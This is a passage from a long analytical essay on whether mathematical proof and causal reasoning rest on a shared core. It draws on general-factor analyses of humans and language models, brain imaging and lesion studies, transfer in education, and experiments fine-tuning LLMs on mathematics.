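Yudkowsky sets g aside for a different reason. It concerns differences within a species, like the speeds of individual pigeons, and these can have very different causes from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. It is hard to see how anyone could write a proof without language, but almost every adult can speak one, and an ability that everyone has can't explain why their scores differ. Lead exposure may explain some of the differences between people, but not why chimpanzees don't prove theorems. He still counts g as some evidence for general intelligence, since without general intelligence there would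 probably be no IQ.

The two kinds of difference may be related. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, found that primate species differ most in the abilities most closely tied to a common factor across species. Those abilities also seem to have evolved faster, particularly among apes and Old World monkeys. Part of the first result may be a statistical artifact, because an ability that hardly varies between species has little variation to correlate with anything. The common factor is also based on differences between species, so it need not be the same as Spearman's g.

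Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for AI because language models differ from one another in size, training and design far more than people do, so correlations among them are more like a comparison between species. Alexander points out that GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both the mathematical and the verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, just as humans beat cows at both.

We can also infer little about extreme cases from correlations. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, once scored 135 on an IQ test, which is higher than about 99 people in 100. Alexander suggests that this is both impressive, because Kasparov was selected only for chess, and surprising, because the best chess player in the world scored no higher than some professors. Both readings fit a correlation of about 0.5 between chess skill and IQ. If Kasparov was five standard deviations above average at chess,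 roughly one person in three million, we would expect his IQ to be 2.5 standard deviations above average, or about 137. By the same reasoning, a machine far better than any human at proofs could be good at causal modelling but not nearly as good as it was at proofs.

### General factors in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and kept 591 after removing models that were too alike. All the correlations among 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. The test that correlated most strongly with the general factor, at 0.96, was a mix of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions.

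The factor is stronger than the human one, but there are some mundane reasons for this. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests have less random error. Nine of the 12 tests also came from one multiple-choice collection, MMLU, so a model that handled that format badly would have lost marks on all nine. Even after filtering, many of the 591 models were probably modified versions of the same few, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests.

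Model size could also explain the correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of leaderboard results and argues that the dominant factor in such data mostly reflects model size. Size would then play the same role as Company A's budget, since a bigger network can be better at everything without using the same parts for everything. But in Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in a network) had a correlation of only 0.54 with the general factor, so it predicted about 29 per cent of the variation in that factor. Some of the rest must come from the quality and amount of training, which can also improve many separate skills together.

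In a study of how the factor changed over time, Krakauer found that the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks. When he removed the part of each score that release date predicted, to allow for general improvement over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent, which is still high. Release date therefore isn't the whole explanation, but adjusting for it doesn't adjust for model size, because companies often release large and small models at the same time.

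He then split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. To see how much of the result could be due to chance, he randomly shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models. The last column of the table gives the share that only one shuffle in 20 exceeded.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component | Share reached by luck |
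|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Too few models to say |

Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of the general factor. The evidence for the fall is suggestive at best. Chance alone could produce a share of 64 per cent with seven models, and it has an even larger effect with four. The older benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When every model scores over 90 per cent, the small remaining differences are largely noise, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely connected as before.

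Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the five benchmark scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He concludes that models gain one skill partly at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone can explain the result, so it is little evidence against a shared core. The general component is very nearly the average of the five scores, and subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so if one is high the others tend to be low. For five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

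In the most recent of these studies, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed the scores of 156 models on ten harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. They suspected that the benchmarks were too similar to reveal much, so they gave ten leading models three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a grid of patterns; a search for tokens hidden in boxes, without reopening boxes it has already ruled out; and a card-sorting test with a secret rule that changes without warning.

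The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which seems to support a general ability, but the individual results support it less. When the boxes were described in words, all ten models did almost perfectly on the easy version. When they had to find the boxes in a picture, scores ranged from 0 to a perfect 1. People did about equally well either way. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks, although with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.7. A general factor calculated from tests that are nearly all text can hide a large weakness in anything else, and causal modelling could be another such weakness.

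### The missing tests

None of the three studies compares a test of proof with a test of causal modelling. The mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, so a model can get full marks without proving anything. The evidence on causal reasoning is even weaker. One of Krakauer's benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, includes questions about whether a typical person would say that one event caused another. Its overall score correlates at 0.96 with school mathematics, but it also covers more than 20 other kinds of puzzle, such as putting words in alphabetical order.

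The test closest to causal reasoning in Ilić and Gignac's study is HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a reluctant dog. HellaSwag scores correlated much more strongly with scores on the reading and knowledge tests (0.79 to 0.95) than with scores on the five mathematics tests (0.37 to 0.61). Some of this gap may come from the difficulty of the tests. The typical model got 82 per cent on HellaSwag and 9 per cent on one of the main mathematics tests, and correlations tend to shrink when many scores are bunched near the top or bottom. HellaSwag is also a weak test of causal modelling, because a model can often pick the right ending based on which words tend to appear together.

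One of Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks is Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by typing commands and seeing what happens. This requires some causal modelling and a lot of technical knowledge. Terminal-Bench correlated at 0.83 with the general factor, and competition mathematics at 0.87. If the general factor were all they had in common, the two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.73. That is fairly high, but differences in the models' size and training could account for much of it.

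Causal modelling may not be a single ability in these systems. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.855 between models' rankings on two mathematics tests, but only 0.06 between their rankings on two tests of common sense, PIQA and SIQA. PIQA involves choosing which of two ways of doing a practical job would work, while SIQA covers why people act as they do and what they will do next. Both need some grasp of causes, so if this result holds more widely, the correlation between mathematics and causal modelling will depend heavily on which causal test a researcher picks.

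*CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested 21 models on whether one statement explains another or is only about the same subject. Larger models did better on other reasoning tasks, but on this one they stayed below 0.55, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Small models rejected too many explanations, and large ones accepted too many. These results are consistent with size improving mathematics but not causal judgement, at least in models of that generation.

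Tests of people provide more direct evidence. In 2012 the PISA tests, which the OECD gives to 15-year-olds around the world, included a test of problem solving. In one task, students got an air conditioner with three unlabelled controls and no instructions. They moved the controls, watched the temperature and humidity, and drew arrows to show which control affected which. This is a small case of finding a causal model by intervention. Scores on the whole problem-solving test, which also included problems with nothing to experiment on, had a correlation of 0.81 with mathematics scores.

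In the PISA results, mathematics correlated slightly more strongly with reading, at 0.85, than with problem solving. The results therefore give no sign of a special link between mathematics and finding causes, beyond whatever makes some students better at all schoolwork. School mathematics at 15 also involves very little proof. The PISA figures allow for measurement error, which makes them higher than raw correlations. A 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence tests and tasks in which people had to explore and control an unfamiliar system.

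### Generality without comparing systems

Every general factor depends on who takes the tests. If all the models in a study improved together, the factor would be strong even if each of them was hopeless at causal questions. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo devised a measure of generality that avoids this, because one can calculate it for a single system. It needs a difficulty h for each problem and the fraction ψ(h) of problems at that difficulty that the system solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

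Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The spread measures how far the successes are from a clean pattern in which the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

S = √( 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and that half the problems at each level are proofs and half are causal questions. One machine solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Another solves every proof and no causal question. Both have a capability of 5 and the same average score, but the first has a spread of √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite, while the second has a spread of √(50 − 25) = 5 and a generality of 0.2.

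Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to judge language models this way. They argue that a system can be broad without any hidden trait called intelligence behind its breadth, so a high generality score would not show that it had a core. However, the spread in their version of the formula grows with capability, so a machine that solves everything up to difficulty 10 oddly counts as less general than one that solves everything only up to 5.

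Even in Hernández-Orallo's version, low generality doesn't show where a system is weak. A machine that solved a random half of the problems at every level would also score 0.2. The choice of difficulty scale matters more. Suppose researchers rate problems by how many existing systems fail them, and those systems are all good at proofs and bad at causal reasoning. Every proof would then count as easy and every causal question as hard. The machine that solves only proofs would seem to solve everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, so it would get a perfect score for generality. To avoid this, researchers would need an independent way to compare the difficulty of proving a theorem with that of finding out why people catch colds.

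## Do people use the same machinery for both?

Scores on tests of two abilities can be correlated even if the abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, so researchers also have to study the brain. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which areas are active during a task. Studies of brain injuries and developmental disorders show which areas a person needs for that task.

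These two kinds of evidence can disagree. When healthy people judge whether a pictured event makes sense, their language areas become active, perhaps because they silently describe the picture. Yet *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that two men who had lost most of those areas could still do the task. Brain scans are also coarse. A voxel, the smallest unit in a scan, typically covers about 17 cubic millimetres and contains several hundred thousand neurons, so two tasks can activate the same voxel while using different neurons.

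Evidence from brain injuries can also mislead. Suppose that after a stroke a woman can still work out why a pump has stopped but can no longer follow a proof. Proofs may just be harder, in which case almost any injury would affect them first. A second patient who can follow proofs but can't understand the pump would rule out that explanation. Neurologists call such a pair a double dissociation. It is the strongest sign of separate machinery, but it shows only that each ability needs something the other doesn't. In Thomson's model, two abilities that share some elements could still show a double dissociation if the injuries damaged the elements they don't share.

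### Mathematics

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics. Each person listened to statements and had four seconds to think before judging them true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about nature or history and others about advanced mathematics, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." The mathematicians got 63 per cent of the mathematical statements and 65 per cent of the general ones right. The other academics got 64 per cent of the general statements right but only 37 per cent of the mathematical ones, barely better than guessing.

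In the mathematicians, algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated the same areas on both sides of the brain. These included the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the top and back of the brain), part of the lower temporal lobe and parts of the prefrontal cortex. These areas also respond to digits and simple sums, and the overlap remained when Amalric and Dehaene excluded every statement that referred to numbers, even indirectly. The areas barely overlapped with those used for language. Effort alone doesn't explain the pattern, because easy mathematical statements activated these areas more than difficult non-mathematical ones did.

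The experiment compared mathematics with general knowledge, not with causal reasoning, and four seconds is too little time to prove much. But it suggests that advanced mathematics builds on the brain's system for numbers, which makes studies of arithmetic more relevant to proof. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, found that the basic layout of the mathematics network is in place before children start school.

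Evidence from brain injuries also separates mathematics from language. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (*Agrammatic but numerate*, 2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". They scored 49, 32 and 38 on 100 spoken sentences of this kind, where guessing would give about 50. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and got 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 such subtractions right. They also understood brackets. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works left to right gets 24 instead of 6, and the men made this kind of mistake at most four times in 64 problems.

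One of their results is a reason to interpret brain scans cautiously. Earlier imaging studies had linked multiplication to the angular gyrus, an area near the back of the parietal lobe, but the two men with extensive damage there got 19 and 17 out of 20 multiplications right. The third, a former professor with advanced mathematical training, still had his angular gyrus and got only 13 right.

The opposite loss also occurs. In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues described a woman who, after a stroke, could not deal with numbers above four, although her language, memory and reasoning were largely intact. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* (Rath, Domahs and colleagues, 2015) reports double dissociations between language and number skills.

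Developmental dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with learning arithmetic, affects roughly one child in twenty. A child with it may struggle to say which of two digits is larger, yet read well and have normal general intelligence. So number skills can develop poorly while many other abilities develop well. But diagnosing dyscalculia doesn't require testing causal reasoning, and someone who is poor at arithmetic may still be able to follow a proof.

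### Causes and physical events

People may have a similar specialised system for causes. In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) showed 12 people videos of unstable block towers. The participants judged either where the blocks would fall or whether the tower had more blue or yellow blocks. The videos were identical and the two questions were equally difficult, but 11 brain areas responded more to the question about falling.

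Predicting where blocks will fall involves imagining the future, which might explain the difference. So in a second experiment, the same people predicted the path of a hidden dot that was either bouncing like a billiard ball or apparently interacting socially with another dot. Five of the 11 areas, in the frontal and parietal lobes, responded more to the bouncing. Areas in much the same places also responded when 65 other people simply watched films, and they responded most to films of objects, which had the most physical content.

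Fischer and colleagues call these areas a "physics engine", after the software that moves objects in video games. They also overlap with the areas for planning movements and using tools. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023), Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues found that people who were good at one physical prediction task tended to be good at the others. A single ability distinct from spatial reasoning explained most of this pattern.

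Intuitive physics is only part of causal modelling, and reasoning about other kinds of causes seems to involve other brain areas. In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, Hauptman and Bedny (2025) had 20 people read pairs of sentences in a scanner. In some pairs, the first sentence suggested the cause of an illness (sitting near sneezing passengers, then having COVID). In others, it suggested why an object had broken (dropping things on the subway, then having a shattered phone). For comparison, the researchers shuffled the sentences so that dropping things came before having COVID.

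Causal pairs about illness activated part of the precuneus, an area on the brain's inner surface that responds to thoughts about people and animals. Causal pairs about breakage activated an area that responds to thoughts about places. No brain area responded more to both kinds of causal pair than to the shuffled pairs. The researchers also located each participant's logic areas by having them judge whether logical statements were consistent. These areas responded no more to causal pairs than to shuffled ones, and if anything slightly less.

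This is one of the few studies to examine logic and causal inference in the same brains, and it is evidence against a common mechanism that covers all causal reasoning. But with 20 participants, it could have missed a weak common response. The task was also very easy. Participants only had to watch for magical events, such as someone's nose turning into a cucumber. They already knew that sneezing spreads disease, so they were using causal knowledge rather than discovering causes. Hauptman and Bedny accept that a doctor searching for an unknown cause may well depend on more general mechanisms.

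### One man who kept both

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that S.A., a man with almost no grammar, could still reason about simple causes. He was also one of the three men who could calculate. At 78, he took part in a study of logic by Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, and solved 25 of 30 puzzles much like Raven's matrices.

So arithmetic, simple causal reasoning and this kind of logic can all survive when grammar is lost. This weakens the idea that grammar is the common core, at least in adults. Language may still be essential for learning these skills in childhood. S.A.'s case can't show whether the surviving abilities share machinery. They may depend on a common system outside the language areas, or on several systems that his injury didn't damage.

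Some researchers doubt that patients like S.A. have lost enough language to settle even the first point. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that such patients keep many word meanings and perhaps some inner speech. S.A., for example, could match 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. Patients who can't do this, and can't produce meaningful language, do much worse at reasoning. But their injuries may also have damaged areas needed for reasoning, so the cause of their difficulty is uncertain.

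### The multiple-demand network

The best candidate for shared machinery in the brain is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active during many different hard tasks, such as holding things in memory, switching attention and resisting a habitual response. Mathematical and causal reasoning both seem to use it. The areas that Amalric and Dehaene found for mathematics overlap with the network. Fischer and colleagues also gave their 12 participants two memory tasks, and 44.7 per cent of the voxels in the physics areas responded to both. However, the overall patterns of activity in the two physics tasks were more similar to each other than to those in the memory tasks.

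In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) describe earlier studies in which damage to the network was associated with a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The size of that loss predicted how badly patients did on several standard tests of mental control, but not on a more lifelike task.

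A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, complicates this. It compared 227 patients, each with damage to one side of the brain, with 165 healthy people on a hard version of Raven's matrices. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially those with damage on the right. If the whole multiple-demand network carried out the reasoning, damage to its parietal areas should have lowered scores too. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, likewise traced both analogy and deduction to the right frontal lobe. A common basis for the two would matter because analogy was one of the more promising candidates for a shared core. But damage to an area that helps people concentrate could also impair both.

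### Reasoning or control?

The network may do the reasoning itself, or it may supply the attention and working memory that any difficult reasoning needs. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports that people with low fluid intelligence make more mistakes as a task involves more rules, and that extra rules can cause mistakes even when people know those rules don't currently apply. They seem to have trouble picking out the part of the problem that matters now. A mathematician with twenty lemmas and a mechanic with twenty possible faults both need this skill, but they also need to know about mathematics or engines.

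Kean and colleagues tested the network more directly, with 17 to 23 healthy adults on each task. In the induction task, people saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to guess the rule. This activated the multiple-demand network more than applying a rule they had been given. The deduction task compared easy arguments with hard ones. An easy one is "If the block is large, it is not yellow. The block is large. So it is not yellow." A hard one starts with the same first sentence, but then says the block is yellow and concludes that it is not large. The hard arguments activated areas outside both the multiple-demand and the language networks. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025) also identifies frontal areas for such reasoning that are distinct from the multiple-demand network.

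These results are evidence against the view that one network does all the reasoning, but the difference between guessing and checking doesn't match the difference between proof and causal modelling. Finding a proof involves guessing which lemma might help, which is more like guessing the rule than checking an argument. A causal modeller also has to deduce what each hypothesis predicts. The two abilities might therefore share one system for guessing and another for checking, although number lists and short arguments are very different from real mathematics or science.

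Another study by the same group found that physical reasoning does not rely on linguistic representations, nor solely on domain-general abstract ones (*Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, Kean, Fung and colleagues). The general network may still contribute.

### One core, separate systems or shared control

Mathematical proof and causal reasoning probably share some brain systems, because mathematics and physical prediction both overlap with the multiple-demand network, and frontal damage makes unfamiliar problems harder. But adults are unlikely to rely mainly on a single core for both, because there are separate areas for illness, breakage, numbers and deduction. If there were such a core, the same areas should be active in both abilities, and damage to those areas should ruin both.

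Shared control over separate systems fits the evidence best. Fischer and colleagues compare the physics areas they identified to a computer's graphics processor, which can draw images, train neural networks or simulate falling objects, but does little for a word processor. Proof and causal modelling could likewise share some brain areas and still need different computations. If control is shared, a patient with damaged control areas would struggle with both a new proof and a new kind of engine fault, but might still remember that there are infinitely many primes and that engines need fuel.

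The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies tested the same people on both proving theorems and discovering unknown causes by experiment. It also lacks a patient who can no longer work out causes but is still good at mathematics. People with apraxia, who lose the ability to use familiar tools, are worth testing for this pattern, because some of them also can't work out what an unfamiliar tool could do from its shape, and their injuries are in much the same places as the physics areas.

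Researchers have found what looks like a multiple-demand network in macaque monkeys too, so shared control can only be part of what makes humans good at both proof and causal reasoning.

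## Does learning one improve the other?

Shared brain areas do not guarantee transfer, so researchers also train people or machines on one ability and test them on another.

### Students of different subjects

In 1990 the psychologists Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett reported how four years at the University of Michigan changed students' reasoning. Some of their questions were about "if … then" rules, as in the card puzzle, and others were about evidence, such as whether a sample was too small or whether something else could explain a result. Social science students improved a great deal on the evidence questions, while natural science and humanities students improved much less. On the "if … then" questions, natural science and humanities students improved much more than social science students, and science students who took more mathematics courses tended to improve more.

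The questions about evidence test a small but important part of causal modelling. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) gives an example about bald eagles. Birdwatchers on an annual count reported 35 per cent more eagles, and someone concluded that the eagle population was rising. A careful reader would ask whether sightings of other birds had also risen, since that would suggest that more people were watching, not that there were more eagles. Missing this is the same mistake as crediting the vitamin pill with the good health of the cautious people who take it.

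In the 1988 study, researchers tested graduate students when they arrived and again two years later. The 24 psychology students improved most on the questions about evidence. The 87 medical students also improved, but the 77 law students and 18 chemistry students showed no reliable change. Chemists do a lot of mathematics, so this is some evidence against transfer from mathematics to causal judgement. Lehman and colleagues think the reason is that chemists mostly study causes that reliably produce their effects, so they have less need to worry about hidden factors. This explanation fits a repeat of the study at another university, where psychology students who specialised in areas close to natural science, such as physiology, improved little.

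None of these results is specific to mathematics students. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, compared students who had chosen to keep studying mathematics with students of English literature. The mathematics students' "if … then" reasoning developed more, although nobody had taught them logic. But they moved towards treating a rule as irrelevant whenever its "if" part is false, which differs from standard logic. Inglis and Simpson, in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study*, consider whether earlier differences between mathematics and arts students came from differences in general intelligence. So the effect of studying mathematics is uncertain even for simple deduction, which is much closer to proof than causal judgement is.

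Learning statistics does help people reason about causes. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples reflect the whole population better than small ones. After one brief session, people reasoned statistically more often and better on a wide range of everyday problems. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett gives the example of a traveller who returns to restaurants where she had an excellent meal and is usually disappointed. Asked why, first-year students nearly always suggest a cause, such as a change of chef. Students who have taken statistics have learned that chance can be enough of an explanation, and are more likely to say that the first meal was partly luck.

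A whole course in formal logic, by contrast, did not improve students' performance on problems like the card puzzle. Nisbett suggests that people already have a rough idea of how samples work, which teaching can refine, whereas some rules of formal logic are too artificial to connect with anything they know. Mathematics about evidence therefore helped people reason about everyday causes, but there is no sign that practice at proving things would do the same.

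### Chess, music and memory training

Psychologists call learning that carries over between loosely related skills "far transfer". In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of many experiments on children. Chess lessons seemed to raise scores on other mental and school tests by 0.34 standard deviations, music lessons by 0.16 and working memory training by 0.12.

However, many of the experiments compared trained children with children who did nothing new. Children may try harder because they are doing something exciting, so a fairer comparison gives the other group a new activity too. In experiments that did this, the effect of music fell to 0.03 and that of memory training to 0.05. In the only chess experiment with such a group, the effect was 0.10. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, put the average far-transfer effect across all such programmes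 at 0.12 before corrections, and at 0.00 when they used only the fairer comparisons and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

The result for memory training matters most here because proof and causal modelling probably both rely on working memory. The training improved children's scores on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even in the fairer comparisons, but it didn't make them noticeably better at anything else. This differs from the mice, whose general scores rose after similar training. People may therefore need working memory for both proof and causal modelling and still not get better at one by practising the other.

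Sala and Gobet favour an old theory that skills transfer between two tasks only to the extent that the tasks share elements. This would explain why learning statistics helps people judge causes, since both involve samples and chance. The theory also predicts that a geometry course would help very little. But none of these programmes taught anyone to prove theorems, and they were much shorter than a mathematics degree.

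### Training a model on mathematics alone

Researchers can't assign people at random to a mathematics degree, but they can give copies of the same language model different training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with an audit of more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. For each test, they calculated the gain relative to the model's score before its extra training:

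gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They averaged these gains over a group of tests and defined a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average gain on other tests) / (average gain on mathematics tests)

An index of 50 means the other scores rose half as much, in proportion, as the mathematics scores. A negative index means they fell while the mathematics scores rose. Each model got one index for other kinds of reasoning, such as science and programming, and one for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. In the main comparison, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index for tasks that need little reasoning, but four of the five trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. Nearly all models of both kinds had a positive index for other kinds of reasoning.

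These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy got reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, one using long, exploratory solutions and the other using short ones. The table gives percentage scores on some of the tests.

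| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitating long solutions | Imitating short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
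| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation made the model worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. One reason may be that reinforcement learning changed the model much less. When asked to write a resignation email, the copy that imitated long solutions made 158 word choices that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which the copy had apparently learned from its teacher along with the mathematics.

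### Better reasoning or better formatting?

The planning test is the closest of these tests to causal modelling, because it includes questions about what actions would do, but its results are the least trustworthy. The questions were multiple choice, and a model could have scored well above 10.7 per cent by guessing, so the original model probably often failed to give an answer in a form that the scoring program recognised. The copy that imitated short solutions got the highest planning score, although it had hardly improved at competition mathematics. All three copies probably learned mainly to finish with a clear answer.

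The planning test also distorts the index. Without it, the index for other reasoning falls from roughly 80 to about 15 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, and to about zero for the copy that imitated long solutions. The copy that imitated short solutions looks like the best example of transfer, with an index of 741.5, because it learned the least mathematics and the index is divided by that very small gain.

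Formatting can exaggerate losses too. On HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is made up, training a model to imitate long solutions lowered its score from 35.7 to 2.3 per cent. Guessing yes or no would score about 50 per cent, so a loss of ability alone does not explain a score this low.

The gains in science and programming are more believable. The original model's science score was already well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a working program. Programming also involves working out what a line of code will do, which is a way of calculating effects from a given causal model. But neither test required the model to discover an unknown cause.

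*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much formatting can affect test scores. It describes models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested on ordinary mathematics problems. On one test, imitation alone raised the score from 13 to 55 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65. On a set of school problems that the original model already answered in the right format, the score was 83 per cent before training, 82 after imitation and 88 after reinforcement learning. The total gain of five percentage points on the school problems is a better guide to how much the model's reasoning had improved.

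*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, July 2025) seems at first to contradict Huan and colleagues about imitation. It found that imitating short solutions raised one model's score on school mathematics from 40.7 to 72.4 per cent but lowered its scores on six of eight general reasoning tests. A larger model, LIMO, had imitated just 817 long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work, and its scores rose by 10.2 per cent in graduate-level science and 11.8 per cent in logic. LIMO also wrote longer answers on subjects other than mathematics, so it may simply have learned to keep thinking.

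LIMO was also in Huan and colleagues' audit, where it had an index of 16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for tasks that need little reasoning. The two studies agree about this model more than their summaries suggest. Long worked solutions can help with other hard problems, but thinking at length doesn't help when a model only has to follow a simple instruction.

### What carries over

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model and tested transfer in several directions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth, from 21.3 to 30.3 per cent. Training on such puzzles raised it to 97.7 per cent. If practice at mathematics strengthened a general ability to deduce, it should have helped much more with these puzzles, which require only deduction.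 The model's science score rose from 10.7 to 19.6 per cent. That is still lower than guessing would achieve, so formatting may explain that gain too.

Transfer in the other direction was far larger. Training on the puzzles alone raised the model's mathematics score by 24.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 25.7 from training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data already included a great deal of mathematics, and that almost any reinforcement learning would improve its use of that material. In that case, a model's gain on a test depends largely on its pretraining data, and a large gain is weak evidence that two subjects share a core.

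Other results differ on the direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that mathematics was the most useful subject to train on and the hardest to improve by training on something else. Its figures are guaranteed minimum scores, so they are hard to compare with ordinary test results. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), cites experiments in which mathematical training improved logic puzzles by 13.35 per cent but worsened programming by 3.23 per cent, whereas Huan and colleagues found a clear gain in programming. The results evidently depend on the model, the data and the tests, so no single experiment can settle the question.

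There is some evidence that models learn ways of working that are useful in more than one subject. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model only on puzzles whose solutions must satisfy several conditions at once. Its best result on very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, rose from 16 to 36 per cent. They divided its reasoning into nine kinds of step and found that reinforcement learning had joined these into longer chains of calculating and checking. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reaches a similar but more limited conclusion. Its models carried over a preference for using a problem's structure, but still needed practice in each subject to do the steps reliably.

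A habit of checking one's work would also help with causal questions. But this is a fairly small common core, because checking a proof is very different from checking a causal claim.

### Training on one causal level

The most direct experiments on causal reasoning both train and test models within that domain. Lu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on 8,000 questions from one of Pearl's three levels, then tested them on all three. Every question gave the full causal model, and an answer had to be within 0.01 of the true probability to count as correct.

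For the two larger model sizes, reinforcement learning transferred to the other levels better than imitation did. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the models trained by imitation learned to answer without working through the problem. On questions about association and intervention, the largest of these models did worse than a copy that had no extra training and was just told to work through the problem.

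The levels share a lot of arithmetic. To find the probability of one variable, a model has to sum over the possible values of the others that affect it. Nine unknown yes-or-no variables have 512 combinations, and writing them all into one sum makes mistakes likely. The larger models learned to deal with one or two variables at a time. They also made fewer errors of principle, such as treating an intervention as an observation. The smallest model was so bad at these calculations at first that it learned to skip them and guess during reinforcement learning.

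Counterfactual questions were harder. They require two linked versions of the causal model, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Even the largest models Lu and colleagues examined did not attempt this, and a hint explaining how made little difference. Imitation outperformed reinforcement learning at every model size when both training and testing used counterfactual questions.

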